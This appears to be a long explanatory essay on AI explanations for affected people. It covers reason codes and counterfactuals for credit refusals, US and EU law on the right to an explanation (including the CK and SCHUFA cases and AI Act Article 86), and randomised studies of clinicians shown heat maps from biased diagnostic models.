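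Both answers are defensible. The broad comparison shows how she differs from applicants in general who pass, while the narrow one shows how people with a record like hers pass. The narrow comparison is probably more useful to her, because she can pay down a card balance sooner than a late payment will stop counting against her. But a lender that wants one method for all its customers has a reason to prefer the broad one.

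### When attribution methods disagree

Lenders also have to choose among attribution methods, and two sound methods can rank the same factors differently. Suppose the model's estimate of risk rises steeply as card debt increases to $20,000 and then levels off, and an applicant owes $60,000. LIME gives her debt a weight close to zero, because nearly all of its altered copies of her data show a debt of around $60,000, where a few thousand dollars more or less makes almost no difference to the estimate. A Shapley value calculated against a debt-free reference applicant reflects the entire rise, so debt may well rank first.

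Both results describe the model accurately. LIME measures how a small change to her application would affect the model's output, while the Shapley value measures how much a feature contributes to the difference between her output and another applicant's. A refusal letter is supposed to explain the decision, so the Shapley value suits it better here. Nair and colleagues reject LIME for these letters for much the same reason. LIME's simple sum may be badly wrong about an approved applicant whose details are very different from hers.

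Disagreement can also come from details that no applicant would think to ask about. To measure what a factor adds, software often has to estimate what the model would have predicted without it, by averaging over people who are otherwise similar. Many credit models work in log odds, the logarithm of the chance of default divided by the chance of repayment. Sudjianto and Burakov give an example in which half the similar people have log odds of 0 and half have log odds of 4. Averaging the log odds gives 2, but averaging the probabilities of default, 50 and about 98 per cent, and converting the result back to log odds gives 1.05. For an applicant whose own log odds are 4, the factor would therefore add 2 by the first method and 2.95 by the second. A gap of that size could easily change the order of the reasons.

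A lender could test how much the choice of explanation method matters by running several methods on a few thousand past refusals and counting how often the main reason changes. The choice would matter little if the main reason rarely changed, but if it changed in a third of cases, a letter that confidently gave a single list of reasons would mislead many applicants.

*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) points out that a refusal letter can discourage discrimination only if it gives the real grounds for the decision. Otherwise, a lender that had turned someone down because of her race could give an innocuous reason instead. Where several explanation methods are all defensible, the lender could do this without lying, by trying each method and keeping the one with the least awkward answer. An auditor could guard against this fairly easily by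 requiring lenders to choose their method and baseline before they see any applications.

### What would have got her the loan

The applicant on the three-factor scorecard has 75 points and needs 110, so any counterfactual explanation must describe changes that would earn her another 35. She could gain them all on debt, by going from 20 points to 55 out of 60, or on history, by going from 25 to 60 out of 70. Income alone wouldn't be enough, because she already has 30 of the 40 points available and full marks would bring her total only to 85.

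None of this is obvious from a list of reasons. If the letter lists debt, history and income, she might look for a better-paid job, but a higher income could never be enough on its own to get her approved. Dealing with the main reason might not be enough either. If the lender compares her with people just above the cut-off, the main reason is history, where she falls 20 points short. Making up all 20 would bring her score to 95, and the lender would still refuse her. She would also have to close the 16-point gap on debt, which would bring her to 111.

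For a model with no published points, software has to search for the change. If x is the applicant's data, p(x) the model's estimate of her chance of default and τ the highest chance the lender will accept, the task is to

find the x′ that makes the distance d(x, x′) as small as possible, subject to p(x′) ≤ τ.

The software looks for the most similar person whom the model would approve. The result depends on how similarity is measured. If the software counts the factors that change, changing debt alone and changing history alone are equally good answers. If it adds up the points gained, every combination that totals 35 is equally good. If it uses straight-line distance, as on a map, it spreads the change as evenly as it can. Income can rise by only 10 points, so the answer is 10 more points for income and 12.5 each for debt and history. Each of these answers would lead the applicant to do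 something quite different.

Distance in the data is also a poor measure of effort. She might have to pay off $12,000 to gain 35 points for debt, but pay every bill on time for four years to gain the same number for history. She can't change her age or her past. Nair and colleagues suggest searching only along the factors that an applicant can change, which is sensible, but someone still has to decide which factors those are. The answer may depend on the applicant, since someone with a rich relative may be able to pay off her debts within days.

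Software that changes one entry at a time can also describe an applicant who couldn't exist. The proportion of available credit a person uses is her balance divided by her limit, so it can't fall while both stay the same. Sudjianto and Burakov avoid this problem by treating all three as a single block. Other connections are looser and easier to miss. For example, an applicant who pays off her oldest card and then closes it may shorten her credit history.

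Finally, the advice can go out of date. Suppose she spends a year reducing her debts and reaches exactly 110 points, but is still refused because the lender has since raised its cut-off to 120 or retrained the model on newer borrowers. Even if nothing has changed, the line between approval and refusal is an estimate from past data, as Nair and colleagues note, and a slightly different sample would have put it elsewhere. Advice that only just gets an applicant over the line is therefore fragile. A lender could help by recommending a safety margin or promising to honour the old cut-off for six months.

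### What the applicant can check

Reason codes are most useful for finding wrong inputs. The CFPB's sample refusal form includes boxes for bankruptcy, repossession and garnishment (a creditor taking money directly from someone's wages). An applicant who has never been bankrupt will know that the lender has the wrong record or the wrong person. The form also mentions her right to a free copy of her credit report, where she can look for the entry. Vaguer codes help less. Under the CFPB's commentary, a lender may write "length of residence" without adding that the period was too short, and it doesn't have to give the figure it used. If the lender has recorded two years at her address instead of twelve, she won't be able to tell from the letter.

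She may also receive a list of reasons for the refusal and a list of factors that lowered her credit score, and the two may not match. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires the lender to give the reasons. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires a lender that used a credit score to disclose the score and usually up to four key factors that lowered it. The CFPB treats these duties as separate. The lender may have refused her because of her income, for example, which a credit-bureau score might not include. The credit bureau can't explain the refusal, because it had no part in the decision and doesn't know the lender's reasons.

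Counterfactuals can also expose a wrong input, and they do it best when they include the applicant's current figure. If she is told "your recorded debt is $31,000, and we would have approved you with a debt of $19,000", she can compare the $31,000 with her own statements. Shapley values alone give her only points, which she has nothing to compare with.

She would find it much harder to check whether the lender followed its own rule. With the published scorecard she could add 20, 25 and 30 and see that the total is below 110. With Shapley values she could confirm that the shares add up to the difference between two outputs, but a lender could invent numbers that do this too. Someone with access to the model could recalculate the shares, or enter the counterfactual's values and see whether the model approves the application. The counterfactual is easier to test because it is a single yes-or-no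 prediction and doesn't depend on a baseline.

None of these reasons can show whether she would have repaid the loan. A factor can lower her score by many points and still add little information about her risk of default. Late payments, recent applications for credit and high card balances are often signs of the same money trouble. Sudjianto and Burakov point out that once a lender knows about the first two, the balances may add little information, even if the model gives them a lot of weight. They propose measuring what each factor adds for a particular person. In their illustration, applicants with a certain record have a 10 per cent chance of default, and learning about one applicant's card use raises her figure to 20 per cent. Her odds of default rise from 10:90 to 20:80, which makes them 2.25 times as high. If the figure had stayed at 10 per cent, she would have had a fair argument that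 the model was counting one problem against her twice. They say this measure can't replace the legal reasons, because it describes how the data relate to default and not how the model reached the score.

### Whether people can use these reasons

Experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025) came to similar conclusions about what counterfactuals are good for. They considered several kinds of credit explanation in the light of European data-protection law, including counterfactuals from a program called DICE. One expert liked that a consumer could verify that "their data are entered correctly". Another thought the explanation would please customers who wanted to improve their creditworthiness and reapply, but found it no help in assessing the risk of discrimination. The experts objected to counterfactuals that a person couldn't act on, and disagreed about whether the format was easy to understand.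 If some of these experts found it confusing, many applicants will too.

*Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (2021) describes a randomised experiment with 400 members of a consumer panel in France, who had to imagine that an AI system had refused them a loan of €1,500. The four scenarios included one with no explanation and one with Shapley values. An experiment like this can measure how people react to an explanation but not whether they could use one, because nobody had a real credit file with a mistake in it or a second application to make. Researchers could learn more about American refusal letters by planting an error in a realistic file, giving people the letter, and counting how many found the error. They could also ask people what they would do before reapplying and run those plans through the model.

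### The law on complex models

Regulation B dates from the 1970s, but its wording covers machine-learning models fairly well. A lender's reasons must be specific, and they must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". The lender must name any factor that was a principal reason, even when its connection with repayment is unclear. The commentary gives "age of automobile" as an example.

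The CFPB applied these duties to AI in two circulars, which are statements of policy for the agencies that enforce the law. Circular 2022-03 says that a lender must still give reasons even if its model is too complex for the lender to understand. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) covers lenders that simply choose the closest reason on the sample form. If a model rejected an applicant because of her profession, giving the reason as "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" would probably be unlawful, even if the lender believed that people in that profession would earn less in future. A lender that cut a customer's credit limit because of where she shopped would probably have to give details, such as the type of shop, rather than just "purchasing history".

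The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, along with its advice on tenant screening. The Act and Regulation B stayed in force. The circulars created no duties of their own, as the 2023 one acknowledged, and they drew heavily on commentary that still stands. A lender that scores an applicant's profession but gives "income" as the reason for refusal is still failing to describe the factor it scored. Applicants have lost an official document that says so plainly, and lenders are probably under somewhat less pressure to take the point seriously.

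In April 2026 the CFPB amended Regulation B, with effect from 21 July. According to *12 CFR Part 1002*, the CFPB's guide to the regulation, the amendments removed liability for disparate impact, narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, and restricted special credit programmes for disadvantaged groups. They did not remove the duty to give reasons for refusal. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, a guide for consumer lawyers, harshly criticises the amendments but lists refusal notices among the parts they left unchanged.

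An applicant therefore has the same right to reasons as before, but she can do less with some of them. Suppose the letter shows that the model marked her down for a factor that disproportionately affects Black applicants and does little to predict default. Under the amended regulation, she would have to show that the lender intended to discriminate. According to the NCLC, mortgage applicants can still bring disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which puts them in a better position than people who want a credit card or a car loan. The amendments may also be overturned. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), an NCLC press release, reports that two organisations, including the National Urban League, sued on 29 October to overturn all three changes. The NCLC is helping to represent them. The National Fair Housing Alliance had already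 brought a separate case.

Colorado will soon give applicants protections that federal law doesn't. From 1 January 2027, banks there will have to disclose when they use AI in decisions that affect customers, show a customer all the data that the AI used to deny her a loan, and give her a way to correct mistakes, according to *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (Crosman, 2026). This is close to the remedy that Huang and Grote preferred for Aisha, whose bank had an old salary on file.

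## A phone customer refused credit and the European right to an explanation

The American duty to give reasons for a refusal covers borrowers but not tenants, because it comes from credit law. The European Union's right to an explanation comes from data protection law, so it can apply to any organisation that makes automated decisions about people. The leading case on this right concerns a mobile phone contract that would have cost €10 a month.

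### A refusal that didn't match the file

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union, identifies the customer only as CK. An Austrian mobile operator turned her down because an automated check by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, a company that sells credit assessments, had rated her creditworthiness as too low. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic behind its assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrecy allowed it to withhold anything it had not already told her.

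The company had told her a score and said it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data about her. According to this information, her credit standing was very good. Yet the phone operator had received an assessment that rated her too risky for payments of €10 a month. An Austrian court later found clear signs that what the company told her was untrue.

CK won in October 2019, when a federal court ruled that the company had broken the law by not explaining itself. She then asked Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, to make the company comply. The council refused because it thought the company had already told her enough, although the company had told her nothing new since the ruling. She sued again, and the Vienna Administrative Court asked the Court of Justice what the company had to disclose. The Court of Justice answered in February 2025,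 more than five years after her first victory. Her case still wasn't over, because the Court interprets EU law and leaves the national court to settle the dispute, according to its press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025).

### Who has to explain a score

CK relied on two articles of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person. An organisation may make such decisions if they are necessary for a contract with that person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the person ask for a human to step in, give their side and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles people to see their data and, for these automated decisions, to receive "meaningful information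 about the logic involved".

But the operator, not Dun & Bradstreet, had refused CK. SafeRent similarly argued that landlords made the decisions, and a US appeals court accepted that kind of argument in the CrimSAFE case. The Court of Justice had already rejected it in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)* (2023). In that case, a lender turned down a woman after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held on her and to erase some entries she said were false. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the factors and their weights secret and said its customers made the actual decisions.

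The German court handling her case saw that the law would have a gap if only the lender counted as making a decision. The agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the lender would have that duty but couldn't fulfil it, because it didn't know how the agency had calculated the score. The Court of Justice closed the gap by ruling that an agency makes an automated decision when it produces a score that a lender relies on heavily.

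That ruling depends a good deal on how lenders behave. Verfassungsblog (2023), a website on constitutional law, notes that the Court relied on the German court's description, in which a poor score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". An agency may owe no explanation under Article 15 if the companies that buy its scores actually weigh them against other evidence. An applicant can't easily find out how much weight those companies give the scores.

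### What the company has to tell her

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that CK has a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data to produce the result. The company must explain this in a "concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form", so that she can understand which of her data it used and how. It can't refuse on the grounds that the method is too complex.

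The word "actually" matters because the operator may have received a different assessment from the one CK saw. If it did, she has a right to see that assessment. The company must also explain how it reached that result and why it differed from the more favourable one she saw.

The Vienna court's expert had wanted CK to get much more, including the mathematical formula, the value the company gave her on each factor, and the exact ranges within which different data earn the same value (everyone aged 30 to 39, say). The Court of Justice didn't adopt this list. It held that neither a complex formula on its own nor a detailed description of every step is concise and intelligible enough. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept a counterfactual explanation in a case like CK's, meaning an account of how far different data would have changed the result. It didn't say that a counterfactual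 will always be enough.

The Court was right that a formula would mean little to most people. But CK could show it to an expert, who might learn more from it than from any plain summary. The ruling allows a company to give both, though one that has given an intelligible summary will probably resist giving the formula too.

It is still fairly unclear what makes an explanation intelligible. *Explainability and Contestability for the Responsible Use of Public Sector AI* (Schmude, 2025) describes interviews with 30 people in Vienna about the AMS algorithm, the Austrian model for predicting job-seekers' prospects. Each person saw slides about how it worked and got further details in writing, in conversation or through interactive controls. People welcomed the chance to talk the explanation through, while those who got the details in writing tended to forget them or couldn't apply them. Credit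 agencies also usually reply in writing. Schmude notes that EU rules don't specify how to make a decision explainable, which leaves much of the interpretation to the organisations they are meant to regulate. After the ruling, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial service providers to make its members aware of the duty.

### Trade secrets

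EU law protects business information as a trade secret if it is secret, if its secrecy makes it valuable, and if its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep it secret. A scoring company's weights may well meet this test, but CK's date of birth does not.

Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when access would compromise a business secret. The Court held that the GDPR rules out such a blanket exclusion because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. If the company thinks a full explanation would reveal a trade secret or another person's data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court. That body, not the company, weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant may see. The GDPR's preamble adds that protecting secrets shouldn't result in telling her nothing.

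CK may therefore never see the weights, but she can have an independent authority examine them. This is better than relying on the company's own account, provided the authority has enough staff and expertise.

### What CK could now find out

CK is now well placed to check the inputs, because Article 15 gives her access to the data themselves and the Court confirmed that she can use it to verify them. She might find an old address or somebody else's debt, or notice that the company left something out. The expert gave her date of birth, address and sex as examples of data the company might have used. If the full list contained nothing about whether she paid her bills, she would have a strong objection to the assessment even if every entry was correct.

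It is much harder for CK to check whether the company has described its rule truthfully. Suppose it gives her 4 points for her age, 2 for her address and 6 for how long she has lived there, and says it adds these together to get her score of 12. But the real formula might ignore age and count the address three times, which also gives 12 (3 × 2 + 6). CK can't tell from her own file which formula is real. Another customer with 4, 8 and 6 points would score 18 under the first formula and 30 under the second, so seeing that customer's points and score would show her which one the company used.

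For this reason, the Vienna expert also wanted CK to receive a list of the scores that the company had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers. To test the formula, CK would also need the other customers' data, at least with their names removed. Under the Court's ruling, the company would give that data to the authority or a court, which might not share it with her. CK can't test a counterfactual either, because she can't rerun the check.

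She would learn least about whether the conclusion was right. The ruling doesn't require the company to show how often people with her score fail to pay a €10 phone bill. She can contest the decision and send in years of paid bills, and a human must then be available to consider them, but the operator doesn't have to reverse the decision.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

A company can stay outside Article 22 by having an employee genuinely decide each case, using the score as one piece of evidence. Article 86 of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, covers these decisions too. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on the output of certain high-risk AI systems and the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect on someone who believes it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's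 role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

The organisation that uses the system must provide the explanation. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for such organisations, the developer must give them the information they need to do so. If a credit agency runs the software itself and sells only the scores, it isn't clear which company must explain the decision to the applicant. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already give her the same right.

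An explanation of the system's role could give her information that a list of factors can't. Suppose a bank replies, "We refuse anyone who scores under 500 unless a manager objects, and no manager looked at your application." She then knows that nobody has considered her circumstances and can ask for someone to do so. If the bank says only that a score "supported" its decision, she learns almost nothing.

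Article 86 covers most of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act. These include credit checks on individuals, so CK's would count. In education, they include systems that decide admissions, assess what students have learned or watch for cheating during tests. A student could therefore ask how far software determined her mark. It is less clear whether she could ask about software that flagged an essay she wrote at home, because the list refers to cheating "during tests". Tenant screening isn't on the list, so a European in Louis's position would have to argue that her tenant score was really a credit score.

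Article 86 doesn't cover most AI in medical devices, because it refers only to Annex III and these systems count as high-risk under Annex I, which concerns product safety. A patient whose doctor used AI to read her scan can't use Article 86 to get an explanation, and Article 22 of the GDPR will seldom help either, because a doctor made the diagnosis. But Annex III does include systems that sort emergency patients by urgency, set prices for health insurance or determine who qualifies for public healthcare. A device used for emergency triage could come under both annexes.

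Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, but few people can rely on it yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk and set out what their developers must provide, but did not change Article 86. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III, including those in credit and education. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026*, a law firm's summary, gives 2 August 2028 as the date for medical devices.

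A bank could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. An applicant could answer that the legislators listed the sections they were postponing, and Article 86 isn't in any of them. Her argument is reasonable, but the amended Act applies to high-risk systems that were on the market before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A bank that keeps using a model it bought in 2025 may therefore never have to answer a request under Article 86. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes, so a student marked by a state exam board may eventually have a firmer right to an explanation than a bank's customer.

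### Do people have a moral right to an explanation?

These legal rights have many gaps, but *The Right to Explanation* (Vredenburgh, 2021) argues that people also have a moral right to an explanation. It bases this right on their interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent one's interests and values to decision makers and to adapt one's behaviour to their rules. A person who knows the rules can plan how to get what she wants and, after a decision, hold someone to account for a mistake or an injustice.

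Vredenburgh argues that people have a right to something if they need it to protect an important and widely shared interest from a persistent threat, and if providing it isn't too great a burden. On this view, informed self-advocacy is such an interest, particularly within institutions that have power over people and that they can't avoid. Decisions that people can't understand threaten this interest. To protect it, people need explanations of how the rules led to a decision and of what justifies those rules. Vredenburgh considers the burden of providing these explanations acceptable, and concludes that people have a right to both.

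For CK, the first sort of explanation might be that her address lowered her score, and the second would be why addresses count at all. She could probably have tried another phone company, so this operator's power over her was limited. But she never chose to deal with Dun & Bradstreet, and the next operator might use it too. Vredenburgh's argument therefore applies better to the credit agency than to the operator, and supports the result in SCHUFA.

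Suppose an agency's scores lead to 100,000 refusals a year, one person in twenty asks for an explanation, and each reply takes 20 minutes. Replying would take about 1,700 hours, roughly a year's work for one employee. Reviewing contested decisions would take much longer, and Schmude warns that challenges could overwhelm public institutions.

A loss of accuracy could be a more serious drawback. If an agency that scores a million people a year had to replace its model with a simpler one, and its error rate rose from 10 to 11 per cent, it would misjudge 10,000 more people. Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes critics who would rather have an accurate system than an explainable one, especially in medicine, where a less accurate system could leave more diseases undiagnosed. But Buijsman also reports that studies haven't found a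 clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. The Court's ruling doesn't force anyone to use a simple model either, since software can search for counterfactuals in a complex one. Buijsman's main reply is that the accuracy of the whole procedure depends on whether people can find and correct mistakes, as well as on the accuracy of the software. That seems correct, and it gives even someone who cares only about results a reason to want explanations.

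Gaming is a more awkward problem. If applicants learn that having a landline raises their score, some will get one without becoming any more likely to pay, and the score will become a less reliable guide. By contrast, someone who pays off her debts to improve her score has done what the lender wanted. A company should hesitate to refuse anyone because of factors that people can easily change without changing the risk. Still, the more exactly it describes its rule, the easier the rule is to check and to game. Explaining one refusal at a time reveals much less than publishing the formula, though applicants could pool their explanations and work out a good part of it.

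Explanations can also be too general to use. "Equal weighting" was a kind of explanation, but it didn't help CK. Buijsman discusses proposals for organisations to publish a system's goals, error rates and biases, and how well human oversight of it works. This information would help people object to the system as a whole, but CK still couldn't tell whether the system was wrong about her. Some decisions may not have a rule that anyone could state precisely. A scholarship committee may discover what it values only as it reads the applications, and criteria stated in advance would probably be either vague or too rigid. Vredenburgh's argument is more convincing for credit, where the company has already decided what it wants to predict.

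The philosophy paper *No right to an explanation* goes further and argues that, in most cases and for most kinds of explanation, people have no such right. CK would probably rather have had a quick appeal to someone willing to read her bank statements than a lesson in credit scoring. But unlike Monica Douglas, the tenant who won her appeal, someone who appeals without knowing the reasons for a decision has to guess what evidence to bring.

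Buijsman's own proposal might satisfy both sides. An organisation should be able to explain its final decision, even if it can't explain the AI that helped. It should therefore avoid using AI to produce a verdict that staff merely approve or reject. A phone company might, for example, refuse only people with two unpaid phone bills in the past three years, and use AI to look for signs that a bill belongs to someone else with the same name. CK could then check the refusal against her own bank statements. A complex score might predict non-payment better, but with €10 a month at stake, the company could probably accept some loss of accuracy.

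## Hospital clinicians shown heat maps from a biased model

Unlike Mary Louis and CK, who could not overrule the scores that counted against them, a doctor who doubts an AI system's diagnosis can ignore it. Regulators have hoped that explanations would help doctors see when they should. In 2023, Sarah Jabbour, a computer scientist at the University of Michigan, and her colleagues published a randomised study in the medical journal JAMA that tested whether explanations do this. AI has improved a great deal since, but the experiment is still unusually informative because the researchers deliberately built flaws into some of the models and so knew exactly what was wrong with them.

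### A pneumonia model that detected age

The participants were 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states, according to University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. In an online survey, each read nine short cases based on real patients with acute respiratory failure, a sudden and dangerous failure of breathing. Each case gave the patient's symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and chest X-ray. The clinicians judged separately whether the patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition.

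The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors, reports that clinicians saw the first two cases without AI, to measure their accuracy alone. They saw the next six with a model's predictions, and the last with advice from an imaginary colleague. Three of the six AI cases used a biased model, according to AHRQ PSNet's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2024), a US government summary. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a heat map with each prediction and 231 to see only the prediction.

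For one of the biased models, the researchers trained software to detect a patient's age from the X-ray and presented its output as a prediction of pneumonia. The model gave a high likelihood of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heat maps highlighted bones, which lose density with age, rather than the lungs. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team thought these maps made the fault obvious and expected clinicians to stop relying on the model.

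They didn't. The accuracy figures below come from AuntMinnie's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*, a report on a radiology news site.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model, prediction only | 75.9% | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat map | 77.4% | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, prediction only | 61.7% | −11.3 points |
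| Biased model with heat map | 63.9% | −9.1 points |

A clinician who realised that the model was responding to bones could have ignored it and scored about 73 per cent, as clinicians did without the model. When shown heat maps, clinicians regained only 2.2 of the 11.3 percentage points they had lost, a difference that wasn't statistically significant and may be due to chance. Without heat maps, most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions that the patients didn't have, and adding the maps did little to prevent these errors.

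Suppose a hospital's model behaves like the standard one for most patients and like the biased one for the rest. On these figures, without heat maps the model would do more harm than good once that second group exceeded about 20 per cent of patients, since 2.9 / (2.9 + 11.3) is 0.20. With heat maps, the threshold would be about 33 per cent. The higher threshold is an advantage if the small differences in the table are real, but a hospital shouldn't count on it.

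The experiment can't show why clinicians followed the biased model. Two-thirds of them didn't know that AI could be systematically biased by patients' demographics, and someone who assumes a model is sound may take a highlighted collarbone as a sign that it has detected something subtle. The participants were fairly young, with a median age of 34, and were generalists. Radiologists might understand the maps better. An online survey also differs from a ward, but that doesn't necessarily make the results too pessimistic. In an editorial published with the study, Rohan Khera of Yale and colleagues expected time pressure to make such errors worse.

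### How a heat map is made

A digital X-ray is a grid of pixels, each with a number for its brightness. The model turns these numbers into a score, say 0.9 for pneumonia. The simplest way to make a heat map is to cover one patch of the image at a time and run the model again. Suppose covering the lower left lung lowers the score to 0.4, but covering the collarbone leaves it at 0.9. The software then colours the lung red and the collarbone blue. This method is easy to understand but slow, because the model has to run again for every patch.

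Most methods use gradients instead. For each pixel, the software calculates how fast the score would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter. If s is the score and xᵢ the brightness of pixel i, the heat at that pixel is

Mᵢ(x) = |∂s/∂xᵢ|

The software can calculate this for every pixel in one backward pass through the network, with the same procedure developers use to train it.

Simple gradient maps have two faults, as *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) explains. They are noisy, because gradients can fluctuate a lot between almost identical images. They can also miss something important if the score has already levelled off, as LIME did with the applicant's $60,000 debt. A method called SmoothGrad tries to reduce both faults by adding random noise to the image many times, making a map for each noisy copy and averaging the maps:

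M̂(x) = (1/n) Σⱼ M(x + εⱼ)

Here n is the number of copies and εⱼ is the noise in copy j.

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) reviewed 51 studies in which health professionals evaluated explanations. Grad-CAM was the most common method in those studies. The network turns the X-ray into a stack of small grids, each with high values wherever a particular pattern appears, such as an edge or a cloudy texture. Grad-CAM weights each grid by how much the score would rise if the grid's values rose, adds the weighted grids together and stretches the result over the original X-ray. The resulting blobs are easier to read than speckles, but mark only a general area.

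These methods also differ in faithfulness. *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging* (2025) reports tests on brain scans for which the researchers knew which regions should matter, including some with an artificial disease in two places. Grad-CAM and another common method, layer-wise relevance propagation, failed these tests, while SmoothGrad reliably marked the right regions. A doctor who sees a heat map usually cannot tell whether it comes from a method that works for that kind of scan.

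### Why the location isn't enough

Even a perfectly faithful heat map leaves most of the diagnosis unexplained. If it colours the base of the right lung, the doctor learns that the pixels there influenced the score, but not how the model interpreted them. Pneumonia and heart failure can both cloud that part of an X-ray, so a model that diagnoses pneumonia and a model that diagnoses heart failure could produce the same map. To decide between the two diagnoses, the doctor has to examine the cloudy patch herself, as she would have without AI.

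A map that highlights an irrelevant region is more informative. It gives the doctor a good reason to disregard the prediction, although it doesn't show that the prediction is false. An 85-year-old may have pneumonia even if the model based its prediction on the patient's bones. The result is especially discouraging because Jabbour's biased models produced these more informative maps. In ordinary use, many wrong predictions will come with a map that highlights a reasonable part of the lung.

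### Neurosurgeons with a more faithful map

Better heat maps and more specialised doctors might have changed the result. Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) tried both in *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*. They compared 16 ways of making heat maps and chose SmoothGrad as the most faithful to their model. They also recruited 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, 21 of them still in training, who looked at brain scans of patients with glioma, a type of brain tumour, and decided whether each tumour was a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade, or a lower grade.

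For each of 25 scans, the neurosurgeons first answered on their own. They could then change their answer after seeing the model's prediction, and again after seeing the heat map. Their average accuracy rose from 82.5 per cent alone to 87.7 per cent with the prediction. It was 88.5 per cent with the heat map, but that further increase could easily be due to chance (p = 0.35).

The model was right on 22 of these 25 scans (88 per cent). The neurosurgeons improved mainly by moving towards its answers, and Jin and colleagues concluded that they didn't achieve complementary performance. The heat maps gave no reasons or descriptions of clinical features that could have helped the neurosurgeons recognise a wrong prediction. Maps that looked more sensible to them didn't always come with better answers. Among the paper's examples, their average rating for the map was 3.1 out of 10 for one correct prediction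 and 4.1 for an incorrect one.

The study's design made it hard to detect much benefit from the maps, because there were only three wrong predictions to catch. A neurosurgeon who had already accepted the model's answer also had little left to gain. There is some sign that the maps did harm. Ud Din and colleagues report that 31 per cent of the changes neurosurgeons made after seeing the maps were for the worse.

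### What the 2026 reviews found

In Ud Din and colleagues' review, 24 of the 33 studies that measured trust directly found that explanations increased it, and 23 of the 34 that measured diagnostic decisions found an improvement. But those 23 include the neurosurgeon study, for which the review cites the whole rise from 82.5 to 88.5 per cent, even though almost all of it came before anyone saw a heat map. If other studies in the count also mixed the benefit of the AI with the benefit of the explanation, the true number is lower. The studies were also small, with a median of ten clinicians, and the reviewers judged only eight of them to have a low risk of bias.

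The results are much worse for safety, which here means whether explanations stop clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Only six studies tested this directly. Two found that explanations helped, two found that they made things worse, one found no effect and one had mixed results. In one of the two negative studies, ten clinicians agreed with the AI 86 per cent of the time even on cases where the researchers had deliberately made its predictions wrong. In the other, 28 clinicians became less accurate as the explanations of breast cancer predictions became more detailed.

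Ud Din and colleagues also discuss an experiment that bears on whether radiologists would have done better than Jabbour's generalists. It involved 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, and heat maps didn't reduce their over-reliance on wrong suggestions. The reviewers left it out of their main count because people had drawn the explanations by hand. That is arguably a strength here, because a poor heat-map algorithm can't explain the result.

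In a 2020 study during routine care, an emergency department gave 45 physicians a model's predictions and Grad-CAM maps while they read chest X-rays for signs of COVID-19. The model was accurate, but the physicians didn't change their diagnoses. Explanations can't improve decisions if doctors ignore the output, though doctors may be more willing to use AI now than they were in 2020.

Explanations that let doctors compare cases or evidence did better than heat maps. In one study of 16 clinicians, accuracy rose from 78.8 to 80.9 per cent when they saw similar past cases. In another, ten clinicians saw evidence for and against a diagnosis, and their accuracy and trust calibration improved. These were the two studies in which explanations made decisions safer. The reviewers think comparison makes people weigh alternatives, whereas they can glance at a heat map without doing so. This is plausible,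 but 26 participants are far too few to settle it. The largest study in favour of such explanations used 118 people who weren't medical experts. The review also found promising results for explanations in clinical terms, such as anatomical landmarks.

A second review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026), set a higher minimum study size. It included only studies with at least 30 health professionals and found 45. Thirteen of them measured how explanations affected performance. Explanations improved it in five, made no difference in six, including Jabbour's, and made it worse in two. These counts don't show how large each effect was, but they give hospitals little reason to expect much from adding explanations.

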